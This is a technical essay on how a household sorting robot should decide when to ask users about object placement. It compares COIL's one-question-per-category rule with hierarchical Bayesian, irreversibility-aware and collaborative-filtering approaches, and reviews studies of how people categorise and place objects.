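The first object the robot asks about may itself be an exception. Suppose each kitchen object has a 10% chance of being one, with exceptions split evenly between bins B and C. If the object the robot asks about is ordinary, copying the answer fails for 10% of the others. If it is an exception, copying fails for 95% of them. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 0.10 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.185. This raises the expected cost of copying from 120 to 205, slightly less than the 220 for asking about everything. The break-even point falls from 20% exceptions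 to about 11%.

The penalty of 100 for a misplaced object matters just as much, and Vats and colleagues chose it rather than measured it. If a whisk on the wrong shelf bothers the user only a little, and the penalty is 25, asking is worthwhile only when four objects in five are exceptions. Many errors may be this mild. In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* (2025), a comparison of tidying models, human raters' judgements suggested that users tolerate reasonable variations in where objects go.

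The same study also contains a hint that models extend preferences too far. One model, APRICOT-NonInteractive, matched users' preferences better than another, ContextSortLM, in two groups of environments but worse in a third, which the study labels "Non-Uniform". According to the study, this is probably because APRICOT-NonInteractive tends to put too many similar objects together. However, the label describes the environments, not the users' habits, so the result doesn't give a value for q.

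### Mistakes that nobody can undo

Suppose one of the ten objects is a china cup that belonged to the user's grandmother. The user wants it in the padded bin C. In bin A it will land among the tins and could break. If the penalty is 1,000 for breaking the cup and 20 for asking a question, the break-even exception rate for the cup is 20 / 1,000 = 0.02. At an exception rate of 10%, copying the answer has an expected penalty of 100, five times the penalty for asking.

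COIL uses the same penalty for every misplaced object, so it can't treat the cup differently. Giving each object its own penalty would be easy but not enough, because the planner multiplies the penalty by the probability of an error, and 1,000 × 0 is still 0. The cup's value can prompt a question only if the robot estimates a nonzero probability of error for the cup.

Expected loss may also be the wrong measure for harm like this. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and must avoid catastrophe, defined as any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error or a crashed vehicle. Most learning algorithms try to bring the average loss per step down to zero, which still permits any number of mistakes if the run is long enough. The paper instead multiplies together the agent's chances of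 avoiding catastrophe at each step. If a robot has a 2% chance of ruining each of ten irreplaceable objects, the probability that all ten survive is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82%.

They first show that, in the worst case, an agent either asks the mentor constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could avoid one with certainty. But if the mentor's way of acting belongs to a class that an agent could learn in an ordinary setting, where mistakes can be repaired, their algorithm does almost as well as the mentor in the long run and asks less and less often.

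Both results rely on an assumption called local generalization, which is a graded relative of the uniformity assumption. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a similar situation, the loss compared with the right action must be no greater than a constant times the distance between the two situations:

| value of the right action for x − value of the action copied from x′ | ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

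Here x is the new situation, x′ is the one the agent asked about, and L is a fixed number. Copying between nearby situations can do only slight harm, but the possible harm grows with the distance between them.

COIL's similarity test fits this formula poorly. On the conveyor, the preference estimator treats any two kitchen objects as matching, with a distance of zero. The right-hand side is then zero for every value of L, so the assumption holds only if copying an answer is exactly as good as following the user's wishes, and a single exception in the category violates it.

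*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) gives a medical example of the same difficulty. Two spots on an X-ray that measure 3 mm and 3.1 mm probably carry similar risks of cancer. But if the risk jumps at 3 mm, a description that records only size may treat two very different cases as similar. The paper's agent avoids mistakes by comparing each new situation with those it has already asked about, so that it can recognise unfamiliar ones. A kitchen robot could do the same if it measured the distance between objects by age, material or owner as well as category. The cup would then be far from the red mug, and the robot would ask about it.

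### Why softer likelihoods don't solve the problem

A simpler fix would be to replace the likelihoods of 1 and 0 with the 0.90 and 0.05 from the original red mug example. No probability then reaches zero, and a 10% doubt about the other objects remains after the first answer. This looks about right for a category where one object in ten is an exception, but the doubt almost disappears once the robot asks about a second object.

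If the user says "bin A" for the red mug and then for a plate, the estimator multiplies each bin's likelihoods from the two answers to predict where the blue mug goes. Bin A gets 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, and the other two bins get 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 each. After rescaling these values so they sum to 1, bin A has a probability of 0.994.

The next table compares this with the correct probability if the user's answers are always right, each object has a 10% chance of being an exception, and the robot is given that rate but not which bin the user normally prefers.

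| Agreeing answers about other objects | Copied with 0.90 and 0.05 | Correct probability of bin A |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.815 |
| 2 | 0.994 | 0.895 |
| 3 | 0.9997 | 0.900 |

The correct figure never rises above 0.90, no matter how many other objects the robot asks about, because those answers can settle which bin the user normally prefers for kitchen things but not whether the blue mug follows that pattern.

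The softened likelihoods fail because they model the user misspeaking. If the user misspeaks one time in ten, two independent answers about the *same* mug should leave little doubt about where it goes. But the answers about the red mug and the plate are not independent evidence about the blue mug, because a habit of keeping most kitchen things in bin A would explain both answers even if the blue mug is an exception.

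This overconfidence again stops the robot from asking. With nine objects left after two answers, the estimator predicts total penalties of about 6, when the true expected total is about 95. Each question carries a penalty of 20, so by this estimate no question can be worthwhile.

Corrections also work badly. If the user now says that the blue mug goes in bin B, the estimator still gives bin A a probability of 0.94, because two answers about other objects outweigh one about the mug. The user would have to say "bin B" three times before it became the more likely bin. By then the estimator would also predict bin B for the remaining plates, because it applies every answer to all later objects in the category.

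### Learning how uniform a category is

The estimator needs a separate number for how similarly the user treats the members of a category, and it should be able to learn that number from the user's answers. Kemp and colleagues explain how with an example from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Someone empties several bags of marbles from a stack and finds that some contain only black marbles and others only white ones. If they then draw a single black marble from the next bag, they can reasonably conclude that the whole bag is black. One marble is normally weak evidence about a bag's contents, but they have learned from the earlier bags that each bag in this stack holds only one colour.

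For the robot, each category is a bag, each object is a marble, and the bin the user wants is the marble's colour. On the lower level, Kemp and colleagues' model estimates the mixture of colours in each bag. On the upper level, it simultaneously estimates two quantities across all the bags. β is the average mixture of colours, and α is small if each bag tends to have a single colour and large if the bags are mixed.

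After training on ten all-white bags and ten all-black ones, the model was given one black marble from a new bag and predicted that 99% of that bag was black. A conventional Bayesian model with α and β fixed in advance predicted 75%. It gave the same figure when the twenty earlier bags each contained both colours, because data from those bags could not change α or β. COIL's category rule is also fixed in advance, but it is equivalent to the extreme assumption that every bag has only one colour.

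People seem to reason on both levels. Kemp and colleagues cite an experiment in which participants imagined meeting one member of an unfamiliar tribe, who was brown-skinned and obese. Participants concluded that most of the tribe had brown skin but gave a much lower estimate for obesity. They often explained that skin colour varies less within a tribe than weight does.

For a single category, the model leads to a short formula. Suppose there are k bins, none of them more popular than the others across the user's categories, and write a for α, also called the concentration. If the user has given n answers about different objects in a category and they all name the same bin, the probability that the next object belongs there too is:

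(n + a/k) / (n + a)

The number a acts as a count of imaginary earlier answers, spread evenly over the bins. When a is close to zero, one real answer outweighs them, and the robot copies it almost with certainty, as COIL does. When a is very large, the real answers hardly count and the probability stays near 1/k, so the robot shares nothing. Laplace's rule of succession, (N + 1)/(N + 2), which Carnap's prior also produces, is the case with two options and a = 2. The conventional model's 75% is the case with two colours, one marble and a = 1.

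The next table groups probabilities into three bins, divided at 0.80 and 0.98. Under COIL's penalties, copying is at least as good as asking once the probability reaches 0.80. For the china cup, that threshold is 0.98.

| Concentration a | Probability after one answer | Agreeing answers needed for 0.80 | Agreeing answers needed for 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.94 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 3 | 33 |
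| 3 | 0.50 | 7 | 97 |

The robot should almost always ask about the cup. For ordinary objects, one answer is enough if the user treats the category almost uniformly. If the user's habits are mixed, the robot needs seven agreeing answers before it can copy that answer to the next object, and with only eleven objects, it may as well ask about most of them.

A contrary answer is no longer a problem. With a = 3, seven answers for bin A and one for bin B, the next object belongs in A with probability 0.73 and in B with probability 0.18. The answer about the blue mug determines where the blue mug goes, but for the plates it counts as one answer among eight.

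The robot can also learn the value of *a*. Suppose, for simplicity, that it considers only two kinds of user, tidy-minded ones with *a* = 0.1 and mixed ones with *a* = 3, and treats them as equally likely at first. It asks about two office things and two toys, and then about one kitchen thing.

| Earlier answers | Probability that a = 0.1 | Probability that the next kitchen thing shares the first one's bin | Expected penalty for copying |
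|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.72 | 28 |
| Both pairs agree | 0.78 | 0.84 | 16 |
| One pair agrees, one does not | 0.19 | 0.58 | 42 |

When the robot has no earlier answers, copying a preference carries a penalty of 28 per object, so the robot should ask again. If earlier answers were uniform within office things and within toys, the penalty falls to 16 and copying is better than asking. A pair of similar objects with different answers has a much larger effect than a pair with matching answers, because a user who treats similar objects alike would rarely give different answers.

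COIL already has part of Kemp and colleagues' model. It uses a Beta distribution to estimate how often lessons succeed, and the Beta distribution is the two-outcome version of the Dirichlet distribution in their model.

### What the robot gives up

The main drawback is that the robot has to ask more than once in some categories. Kemp and colleagues compared ways of spreading 64 marbles over bags that each held marbles of one colour. Their model became most confident that bags are uniform when it saw two marbles from each of 32 bags. With 32 marbles from each of two bags, it learned a lot about those two bags but little about bags in general. With one marble from each of 64 bags, it learned nothing about uniformity, because one marble can't show whether the marbles in a bag match.

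The category rule is meant to limit the robot to one question per category, so a robot that follows it can work through every category in the house without collecting any evidence about whether the rule suits its user. With the values COIL uses, asking a second question in each of three categories would add 60 to the total. That is less than the penalty for one misplaced object, and the answers would also settle where three more objects go.

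Sixty-four answers would be far too many for a household, but the model can learn from fewer. In another simulation, Kemp and colleagues gave it eight objects, two from each of four categories, and it learned that members of a category tend to share a shape. There were ten possible shapes, so a match was unlikely to be a coincidence. With three bins, two objects land in the same bin by chance a third of the time. A robot choosing among 20 shelves and drawers would learn more from each match.

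COIL's planner would also need to change. It evaluates one question at a time, but the first answer in a category can't show whether the person's preference is the same for every object in it. The benefit of learning this begins only with the second answer, and part of it comes when the robot reaches other categories. The planner would therefore tend to undervalue the first question.

When the robot meets its first category, it has no earlier ones to learn from, so it must also start with an assumption about how uniform categories are. Kemp and colleagues start with a weak expectation that bags are uniform, an exponential distribution for α with a mean of 1, and report that their qualitative results don't depend much on that choice. The starting assumption matters more for a robot that has to decide after one or two answers. At a = 1 it would wait for three agreeing answers before copying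 the preference to other objects, and at a = 0.1 for only one.

A single value of α for the whole house could also mislead the robot, because a user may be strict about tools and casual about mugs. Kemp and colleagues extend their model to sort categories into groups, each with its own α and β, and to work out the number of groups from the data. In a home with only a few categories, though, the model would have very little data for each group.

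Even a perfect estimate of a doesn't identify which objects are exceptions. The model treats the objects in a category as interchangeable, so a robot that has learned that one kitchen object in ten belongs elsewhere gives every object it hasn't asked about the same 10% chance. Under COIL's settings, it would still copy the answer and put the blue mug in bin A, because an expected penalty of 10 is too low to justify a question. But it would have a realistic estimate of the risk, so it would ask about the china cup and would ask users with mixed habits more often.

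### Partial sharing in recent preference models

Several preference models from 2025 and 2026 partially share information between people or between features, but not between the objects in one person's category. The closest example in robotics is PREC, from *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026). It sorts users into clusters, pools the feedback within each cluster, and keeps revising both the clusters and their preference models. In a test with 30 users across four environments, this produced more stable clusters than learning a separate model for each user first and clustering afterwards.

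The same procedure could, in principle, sort one user's objects. The robot would group objects by how the user wants them handled instead of starting with a category like "kitchen things", so the blue mug could end up with the pens. But PREC had 50 pieces of feedback from each user, while a household robot has perhaps one answer per object and often none. Such a method can't group an object that nobody has asked about unless the robot also uses the object's other properties.

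A robot can also identify what its earlier evidence doesn't cover. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a person has taught the robot by demonstration but paid no attention to some features of the task. The robot keeps what it learned about the features the person did attend to and resets its prior to flat for the others, so it learns about those only from new questions. COIL does the opposite when it applies an answer about a mug to a banana and treats it as certain. But resetting the prior this way requires the robot to work out what the teaching left open, and it can't tell from an answer of "bin A" whether the user was thinking about mugs, kitchen things or this particular mug.

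Outside robotics, *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025) uses a hierarchical prior for some of the parameters in a model of how people choose. It estimates the prior's settings from the data because badly chosen settings would introduce bias, which is also the reason to learn *a* rather than fix it in advance.

*Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), which is about language models, adds a test of whether sharing helps. One learner starts each new user from patterns found in earlier users, and another learns only from the current user's choices. An "evidence gate" lets the first learner choose the questions only while it predicts earlier users' choices better than the second. A sorting robot could apply a similar gate to categories by checking whether copied answers predict the user's actual answers better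 than treating each object separately does. To check this, the robot would have to ask about some objects for which it already has a copied prediction, even though its own estimator rates those questions as a waste of 20.

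## Do people treat objects of one category alike?

The category rule is worth using under COIL's penalties only if people make exceptions for at most about 11% to 20% of a category. The 10% in the examples above was made up, so we don't yet know how often real people make exceptions.

### How people generalise within a category

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied the related question of when people think that what is true of some members of a category is true of others. Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues (1990), in *Category-based induction*, examined arguments such as "Grizzly bears love onions. Therefore, all bears love onions." They proposed that people find such an argument stronger if the category in the premise resembles the category in the conclusion, and also if it resembles the members of the smallest category that includes both. Psychologists call the second kind of resemblance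 coverage. In an argument from mugs to plates, the smallest such category might be crockery, so the argument's strength would depend partly on how well mugs represent crockery as a whole. A model based on these two kinds of resemblance accounted for 13 regularities in people's judgements.

Varied evidence is persuasive partly because of its coverage. A mug and a frying pan together resemble more of the things in a kitchen than two mugs do. *Properties of inductive reasoning* (Heit, 2000), a review of 25 years of experiments, lists this preference for varied evidence among the main findings, although too much variety may not help. COIL's all-or-nothing category test ignores such differences.

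People also generalise more from typical members of a category than from unusual ones. In a 1975 experiment that Heit describes, Lance Rips asked people to suppose that every member of one species on an island had a new disease, and to estimate how many members of other species had it. They generalised more from bluejays, which are typical birds, than from geese. But all else being equal, they applied a conclusion to geese as readily as to bluejays. A robot that did the same would apply a learned preference to a bread knife as readily as to a plate, although unusual members of a category are presumably the most likely exceptions.

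People adjust for how much a category varies. In the experiment with the imaginary tribe, participants hesitated to generalise about obesity, but when they heard that one sample of a made-up substance called floridium conducted electricity, they concluded that most or all of it did. The breadth of the category matters too. Susan Gelman told children that a daffodil had an unfamiliar property, then asked about another daffodil, a rose, a houseplant and a bowl. The children were most willing to extend the property to the other daffodil, and grew less willing as the categories broadened. People would probably find it more natural for a robot to generalise from one mug to another than from a mug to everything in the kitchen.

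These experiments show what people expect, but they don't measure how often exceptions occur. Most of them ask about natural properties, such as a disease or an internal organ, which members of a species might share for biological reasons. By contrast, a person decides where each mug goes. Heit also reports that people generalise some properties, especially idiosyncratic or temporary ones, much less than others. A robot designer needs to know whether "belongs on the top shelf" is more like a biological property, such as having a spleen, or a temporary one, such as being wet.

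### One object in several categories

A category rule also needs a list of categories, and people use more than one. In the seven studies in *Food for thought* (Ross and Murphy, 1999), people grouped foods both by kind, such as vegetables and meats, and by the situation in which they eat them, such as breakfast foods and snacks. Kind influenced how people sorted foods more than situation did, but both mattered. Situational groups came to mind less readily than kinds, but more readily than groups invented for the occasion.

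In two of the studies, people used both sorts of category to make inferences about foods, but each suited some inferences better than others. Knowing that a food is a meat helps someone infer which nutrients it contains, but knowing that it is a breakfast food helps more in predicting when a friend will eat it. Most objects belong to several categories. A bagel, for example, is both a bread and a breakfast food (Murphy and Ross, 1999, *Induction with cross-classified categories*).

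A robot with a single list of categories can therefore mistake an orderly user for an erratic one. Suppose a user keeps breakfast foods on one shelf and dinner foods on another:

| | Breakfast shelf | Dinner shelf |
|---|---|---|
| Grains | cereal, oats | rice, pasta |
| Preserves | jam, honey | chutney, tomato paste |

If the robot's list has only "grains" and "preserves", it asks about the cereal and copies the answer to the oats, rice and pasta, which is wrong for two of the three. The same happens with the preserves. The robot misplaces four of the six foods it didn't ask about. Under COIL's values, the penalty for these mistakes is 400, while the penalty for asking six more questions would have been 120. If its list has "breakfast" and "dinner" instead, two questions are enough and it makes no mistakes.

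The same user follows a strict rule in both cases. The exception rate therefore depends on how the robot's designer divided up the objects as well as on the user. The blue mug that holds pens was an exception among kitchen things, but it would be ordinary in a category called "things for the desk".

Even with one list, it can be unclear which objects belong in a category. *Nature of Categories*, a textbook chapter, describes a study in which people answered questions such as "Is a sponge a kitchen utensil?" twice, two weeks apart. For borderline items, they changed their answers up to 22% of the time. The study measured how consistently each person applied a word, not whether people agreed with each other or how they treated the objects. Someone can be unsure whether a sponge is a utensil but always keep it by the sink.

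A robot could instead form its groups from what the user does. In *Towards Grounding Concepts for Transfer in Goal Learning from Demonstration*, Chao, Cakmak and Thomaz had five people show a robot how to put away tea bags, markers and other objects. The robot extracted concepts such as "green" and "on the shelf" from two of the tasks and reused them in three later ones. It also learned a condition nobody intended. The teachers were moving green tea bags to the right side of the table, so they always started with ones on the left, and the robot treated "on the left" as part of the task. Groups learned this way can fit the user better than a fixed list, but with only a few demonstrations, the robot can also group objects by a feature they share only by chance.

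### Agreement between people

Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022), in *Housekeep*, asked 372 people where household objects belong, recruiting them through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each worker saw an object, a room and all the receptacles in that room. The worker sorted the receptacles into places where the object might lie before someone tidies up, places where it belongs afterwards, and places where it would be implausible. Workers also ranked the receptacles in the first two groups. The study covered 268 kinds of object in 17 kinds of room, with ten workers for each pairing of object and room. The workers spent 1,633 hours in total.

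Kant and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if people agree no more often than chance would predict. If two workers would match half the time by chance but match 70% of the time, kappa is (0.7 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.4. About 90% of the Housekeep data showed "fair to moderate" agreement, which on the usual scale means a kappa between roughly 0.2 and 0.6. This somewhat overstates the agreement, because Kant and colleagues kept only the eight annotations out of ten that agreed most.

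Agreement was higher for sports equipment, tools and stationery. It was low for fruit, medicines and packaged food, which different people keep in cabinets, on counters or in the fridge. It would be easy to conclude that the category rule is safe for tools and risky for fruit, but agreement between people does not show whether any one person treats a category uniformly. Two imaginary pairs of households show why:

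| | Anna | Ben | Agreement between them | Does one answer predict the other fruit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pair | apples and bananas in the fridge | apples and bananas in a bowl | none | always |
| Second pair | apples in the fridge, bananas in a bowl | apples in the fridge, bananas in a bowl | complete | never |

The first pair resembles the user who keeps all the kitchen things in the garage, for whom asking one question works better than relying on other people's homes. For the second pair, other people's homes would predict preferences perfectly, and copying an answer from apples to bananas would always be wrong. Testing the uniformity assumption requires measuring how consistently each person treats objects of the same category. Low agreement between people is a reason to ask the user, but the robot can't use it to decide how far to extend the answer.

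The Housekeep judgements may not describe the workers' own habits. The instructions asked where an object is likely to be in a clean house, so a worker who keeps medicines in a kitchen drawer could reasonably have chosen the bathroom cabinet. Workers also had to assume that utensils were clean and packaged food was unopened. In a real kitchen, an unopened jar of jam may belong in the cupboard and an opened jar of the same jam in the fridge, a difference that can't be determined from their category.

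Researchers could still use the same data to study individuals. The totals imply that each worker judged an average of about 120 combinations of object and room. If the combinations were random, they would include roughly 30 pairs of objects from the same broad category in the same room. If the records identify the workers, a researcher could check how often each worker chose the same receptacle for both objects. This would compare each person's choices with their own other choices, although many of the pairs would be useless, such as a fork and a spoon in the bathroom, and the results would describe ideas about a typical house.

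### Objects with and without a fixed place

People also differ in whether they keep an object in a regular place. In *When to Personalize Household Object Search*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) present PerSim, a system that helps a robot look for misplaced things. They asked 200 people about 15 everyday objects. For each object, participants reported which rooms it is usually in, what is usually near it, and how fixed its place is (its "rigidity"), on a scale from 1 (random) to 5 (fixed).

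Objects in the same category can also differ in rigidity, as the kitchen objects did. Dish soap was one of four "anchors" with an average rigidity of at least 4.3, along with toothbrushes, pillows and blankets. Mugs, plates and water bottles all scored lower. An answer about where the dish soap goes will probably still be right next month, but an answer about a water bottle may describe only where its owner last put it.

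PerSim uses rigidity to decide how much to personalise its predictions. It combines two estimates of where an object is, one from how often people in general keep it in each room and one adjusted to the resident's personality. The weight on the personalised estimate is:

weight = (4.3 − rigidity) / (4.3 − 3.8), limited to between 0 and 1

For an object with a rigidity of 4.05, the robot gives the personalised and general estimates equal weight. It uses only the personalised estimate at 3.8 or below, and only the general one at 4.3 or above.

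To test this approach, Li and colleagues showed participants pairs of predictions without saying which was personalised. Leaving out ties, participants preferred the personalised prediction 28.4% of the time for anchors and 36.3% for the least fixed objects. The difference was statistically significant, so personalisation was relatively more useful for objects without a fixed place. But participants still chose the general prediction more often for both kinds of object.

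In simulated homes, the personalised model had a clearer advantage. The table shows how often each method's first guess was the right room.

| Objects | General estimate | Personalised estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | 78.4% | 78.0% |
| Moderately fixed | 52.1% | 54.3% |
| Least fixed | 47.8% | 61.0% |

A language model trained on the survey answers generated the movements of objects in those homes. The predictor learned from the same kind of generated data, so the gain of 13 percentage points for the least fixed objects shows that the predictor can recover a link between personality and placement in the simulation. The gain is weaker evidence that the link is as strong in real homes.

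PerSim personalises its predictions using a ten-item personality questionnaire, not anything the resident has said about their belongings. Asking Anna where she keeps her mugs would give a robot much better information than knowing how conscientious she is, so the modest preference for personalised predictions is not a reason to avoid asking.

High rigidity does not mean a low exception rate either, because rigidity describes whether one object stays in the same place over time, while the uniformity assumption compares different objects. Someone may always keep the dish soap by the sink, the plates in a cupboard and the bread knife in a drawer, so an answer about one would be wrong for the other two. But all three are in the kitchen, and PerSim's survey covered only rooms. It could show whether people who keep their mugs in the kitchen also keep their plates and water bottles there. That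 would help a robot choose between a few large boxes, but not between shelves.

### One person's arrangements

Studying a single person's choices requires watching that person place several objects. In *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go*, 63 people did this online in a simulated kitchen and living room. In each room, they arranged one set of objects from scratch and rearranged another layout to suit themselves. After each task, they rated how well 12 statements, such as "I placed each item based on my everyday routine", described what they had done.

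The ratings measure people's reasons, not how often they put similar objects together. But the reasons suggest why people sometimes separate similar objects. For instance, the statements about semantic coherence cover both objects that people use together and objects with a similar purpose. These two criteria can conflict, as with the mug that stands by the kettle instead of with the glasses.

Habitual convenience can separate even two mugs. The study turns each construct into a score that a planner can calculate. For convenience, the planner compares how often someone uses an object with how easy its receptacle is to reach, both on a scale from 0 to 1. It squares the difference, so a smaller number means a better fit. Suppose that a user drinks from one mug every day (1.0) and gets another out only for guests (0.1):

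| | Open shelf, reach 1.0 | High cupboard, reach 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday mug | 0 | 0.64 |
| Guest mug | 0.81 | 0.01 |

A user who cared mainly about convenience would keep the everyday mug on the open shelf and the guest mug in the high cupboard. A robot that used only the category "mug" would not predict that the two belong in different places.

The data in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context* come closer to testing the assumption. Each of 72 online participants arranged six sets of objects in the same place, such as a pantry, a fridge or a bathroom cabinet, which produced 432 arrangements of 93 kinds of object. The study also compared five people's arrangements of a fridge with those of two artificial users who followed fixed rules, such as putting all the produce on the middle shelf. It used WordNet, a database of English words organised by meaning, to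 score how similar the arrangements were. The real people's arrangements were less similar to one another than the artificial users' were, even when they came from the same person.

This is a warning for anyone who tests a robot on artificial users with tidy rules, because real people are less regular, but it doesn't show how often people make exceptions. According to the study, when several shelves are identical, people often care more about which objects are together than about which shelf they are on. Someone might put all the mugs on the left shelf one time and on the right shelf the next. That person still treats the mugs alike each time, so a robot could safely apply an answer about one mug to the rest, as long as it asked again the next time.

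In another example from the study, a user puts a jar of peanut butter in different places but prefers to keep it beside the bread, with the other sandwich ingredients. As with the breakfast shelf, the user's rule is based on what the food is for.

Simulated arrangements also lack the history of a real home, where things end up in odd places because a cupboard was full or a child had to reach the cups. Cha, Forlizzi and Srinivasa (2015), in *Robots in the Home*, studied how people organise their kitchens. They released a dataset of real kitchens and tried using it to return objects to their places. Real kitchens are also imperfect evidence of preferences, because an object's place may reflect a compromise between several people or may not reflect anyone's wishes.

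### How to measure the exception rate

None of these studies measures how often a person wants an object handled differently from the rest of its category when a robot offers a fixed set of options. Abdo and colleagues studied the related question of which objects a person wants together, but did not set out to measure this. A researcher could do so without much difficulty by listing ten kitchen objects from each participant's home and asking separately, in random order, which of the robot's receptacles each one belongs in. The researcher could then count how often two objects from the same category get different answers, which is how often copying an answer from one to the other would be wrong.

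If a participant puts nine of the ten objects in bin A and one in bin B, 9 of the 45 pairs, or 20%, are split between the bins. Copying an answer from one randomly chosen object to another then carries an average penalty of 20 under COIL's values, the same as asking.

The researcher would also need to report the results for each person, because the same average can describe very different users. Pairs of objects would differ 20% of the time if every participant had one exception in ten objects, but also if 70% of participants kept everything in the category together and the other 30% scattered their things at random over three bins. The model of Kemp and colleagues learns how uniform each user is, which would help a great deal in the second case but little in the first, where every user has one odd object.

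Some differences between answers would be slips or changes of mind. The researcher could estimate how many by asking about some of the objects again two weeks later. If people gave different answers 8% of the time when asked twice about the same mug, and 25% of the time when asked about two different kitchen objects, about a third of the apparent exceptions might be noise.

Finally, the result would hold only for the categories and options tested. For a broader result, the researcher would have to compare mugs with each other and with other kitchen items, and offer both three large boxes and the twenty shelves and drawers of a real kitchen.

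## Shelf-sorting robots that also learn from other people's homes

A robot does not need a list of categories if it learns which objects a person keeps together. Abdo, Stachniss and colleagues at the universities of Freiburg and Bonn built such a robot in 2015, ten years before COIL. For *Robot, Organize my Shelves!*, they asked more than 1,200 people which groceries they would put on the same shelf, and used the answers to predict how a new user would sort theirs. If the robot has no evidence about an object, it can use evidence from similar objects in the same home, or from people with similar habits who have already placed that object.

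### Pairs instead of categories

The robot stores preferences about pairs of object classes, such as coffee and tea. A rating of 1 means the user wants the two in the same container, and 0 means they want them apart.

The rating doesn't specify which container that is. If a user keeps all the kitchen things in the garage, the robot can use the first few on the garage shelves to work out where the others go. Pairwise ratings also work for a user with a breakfast shelf and a dinner shelf, who would rate cereal and jam 1 but cereal and rice 0. A robot with a fixed category of "grains" can't represent that preference.

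The drawback is the number of pairs. Even 22 groceries form 231 pairs, far too many to ask one person about. Abdo and colleagues therefore use a large table with a row for each pair and a column for each user. Most of its cells are blank, and collaborative filtering fills them with predictions:

predicted rating = μ + b(pair) + b(user) + s(pair) · t(user)

Here μ is the average of all known ratings. The term b(pair) is higher for pairs that most people keep together, such as salt and pepper, than for pairs such as sugar and tuna. The term b(user) is high for someone who tends to put things together more than others do. The terms s(pair) and t(user) are lists of three numbers each. The dot means the program multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results, which captures tastes that the averages miss. The program chooses all these values together to minimize the squared errors on the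 known ratings plus a small penalty for large values.

A made-up example with one number per list shows how an answer about one pair of objects affects predictions about others. Suppose μ is 0.5, both b terms are zero, and a new user is asked only about tea and sugar. If we ignore the small penalty, the program sets t to match the user's answer.

| Pair | s | Prediction after "together" (t = 0.625) | Prediction after "apart" (t = −0.625) |
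|---|---|---|---|
| Tea and sugar | 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Coffee and honey | 0.7 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Sugar and flour | −0.6 | 0.13 | 0.88 |

The answer "together" leads the robot to predict that coffee and honey will share a shelf, although neither was in the question, and that sugar and flour will be apart. The robot can make these predictions because of the values of s, which come from other people. In the survey, people did tend to rate coffee and honey much as they rated tea and sugar.

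The calculation with the two mugs had no way to learn how a user's wishes for two objects are related, and COIL assumes that they always match. The shelf robot estimates the relationship from people who have expressed both wishes, and it can find that having one preference makes another less likely.

The robot still needs at least one rating from the new user. It can often get some without asking, by looking at the shelves and recording a 1 for any two objects on the same shelf and a 0 for any two on different shelves. Fifteen objects already in place provide 105 ratings. If it has to ask, it groups pairs with similar values of s into clusters and asks about one pair from each, because a second question from the same cluster would probably get a similar answer.

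### Objects that nobody has rated

If no user has rated any pair that includes salt, the table can't provide a value of s for those pairs. The robot then looks salt up in the product hierarchies of online shops, where canned tuna might come under "Canned Foods" and canned foods under "Groceries". It measures the similarity of two products by how far down the hierarchy they separate:

similarity = depth of the lowest heading they share / average depth of the two products

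In an example from Abdo and colleagues, canned tuna is two steps below the top of the hierarchy and canned beans are three. Their lowest shared heading, "Canned Foods", is one step down. Dividing that depth by the two items' average depth gives a similarity of 1 / 2.5 = 0.4. Salt and pepper are both three steps down and share the heading "Spices and Herbs" at the second step, so their similarity is 2 / 3, or about 0.67.

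To predict whether the user wants salt with the coffee, the robot starts with the similarity of salt and coffee. It then corrects this figure using objects the user has already rated with coffee. For each one, it calculates the difference between the user's rating and the hierarchy-based estimate, then averages these differences, giving more weight to objects that resemble salt.

Suppose the hierarchy gives salt, pepper and olive oil each a similarity of 0.2 to coffee. The user keeps pepper with the coffee and olive oil somewhere else, so the departures are 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 for pepper and 0 − 0.2 = −0.2 for olive oil. If salt is twice as similar to pepper as to olive oil, the weighted average of the departures is about 0.47, and the predicted rating for salt and coffee is 0.2 + 0.47 = 0.67. Pepper affects the prediction more than olive oil does, but both contribute, whereas COIL's similarity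 test treats objects as either similar or not.

The robot uses hierarchies from several shops and tests each one on the user's known ratings. It hides these ratings one at a time, uses the hierarchy to predict each from the others, and gives more weight to hierarchies that predict well. Hierarchies that predict badly get no weight. COIL has no comparable check on its categories.

### From ratings to shelves

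Predicted ratings can conflict. Someone may want pasta with the rice and pasta with the tomato sauce, but not rice with the sauce. Abdo and colleagues treat the objects as points joined by lines, with each pair's rating as the strength of its line, and divide the points into groups so that the total strength of the lines they cut is as low as possible. If pasta and sauce have a rating of 0.9, pasta and rice 0.8, and rice and sauce 0.1, the best way to fill two shelves is to put the rice on its own. That cuts lines with a total strength of 0.9, while separating the sauce would cut 1.0 and separating the pasta 1.7.

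Finding the best division takes too long when there are many objects, so the robot uses an approximation called spectral clustering. It also uses this calculation to estimate how many shelves to use.

### Tests with toys, groceries and a robot

In the first test, 15 people sorted 26 toys into up to six boxes. One cluster of people put all the building blocks in one box, while another separated them into standard bricks, car-shaped blocks and the rest. The uniformity assumption therefore held for building blocks only in the first cluster.

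Abdo and colleagues scored the predictions with the F-score, which penalises both false and missed predictions and equals 1 when every prediction is right. Collaborative filtering scored 0.98 to 0.99 on pairs of toys, compared with 0.89 for predicting everyone's average rating. However, a few wrong pairs are enough to spoil an arrangement. Given a person's ratings for 100 of the 325 pairs, the system reproduced all of that person's boxes 55% of the time. Given 300 pairs, it did so 80% of the time.

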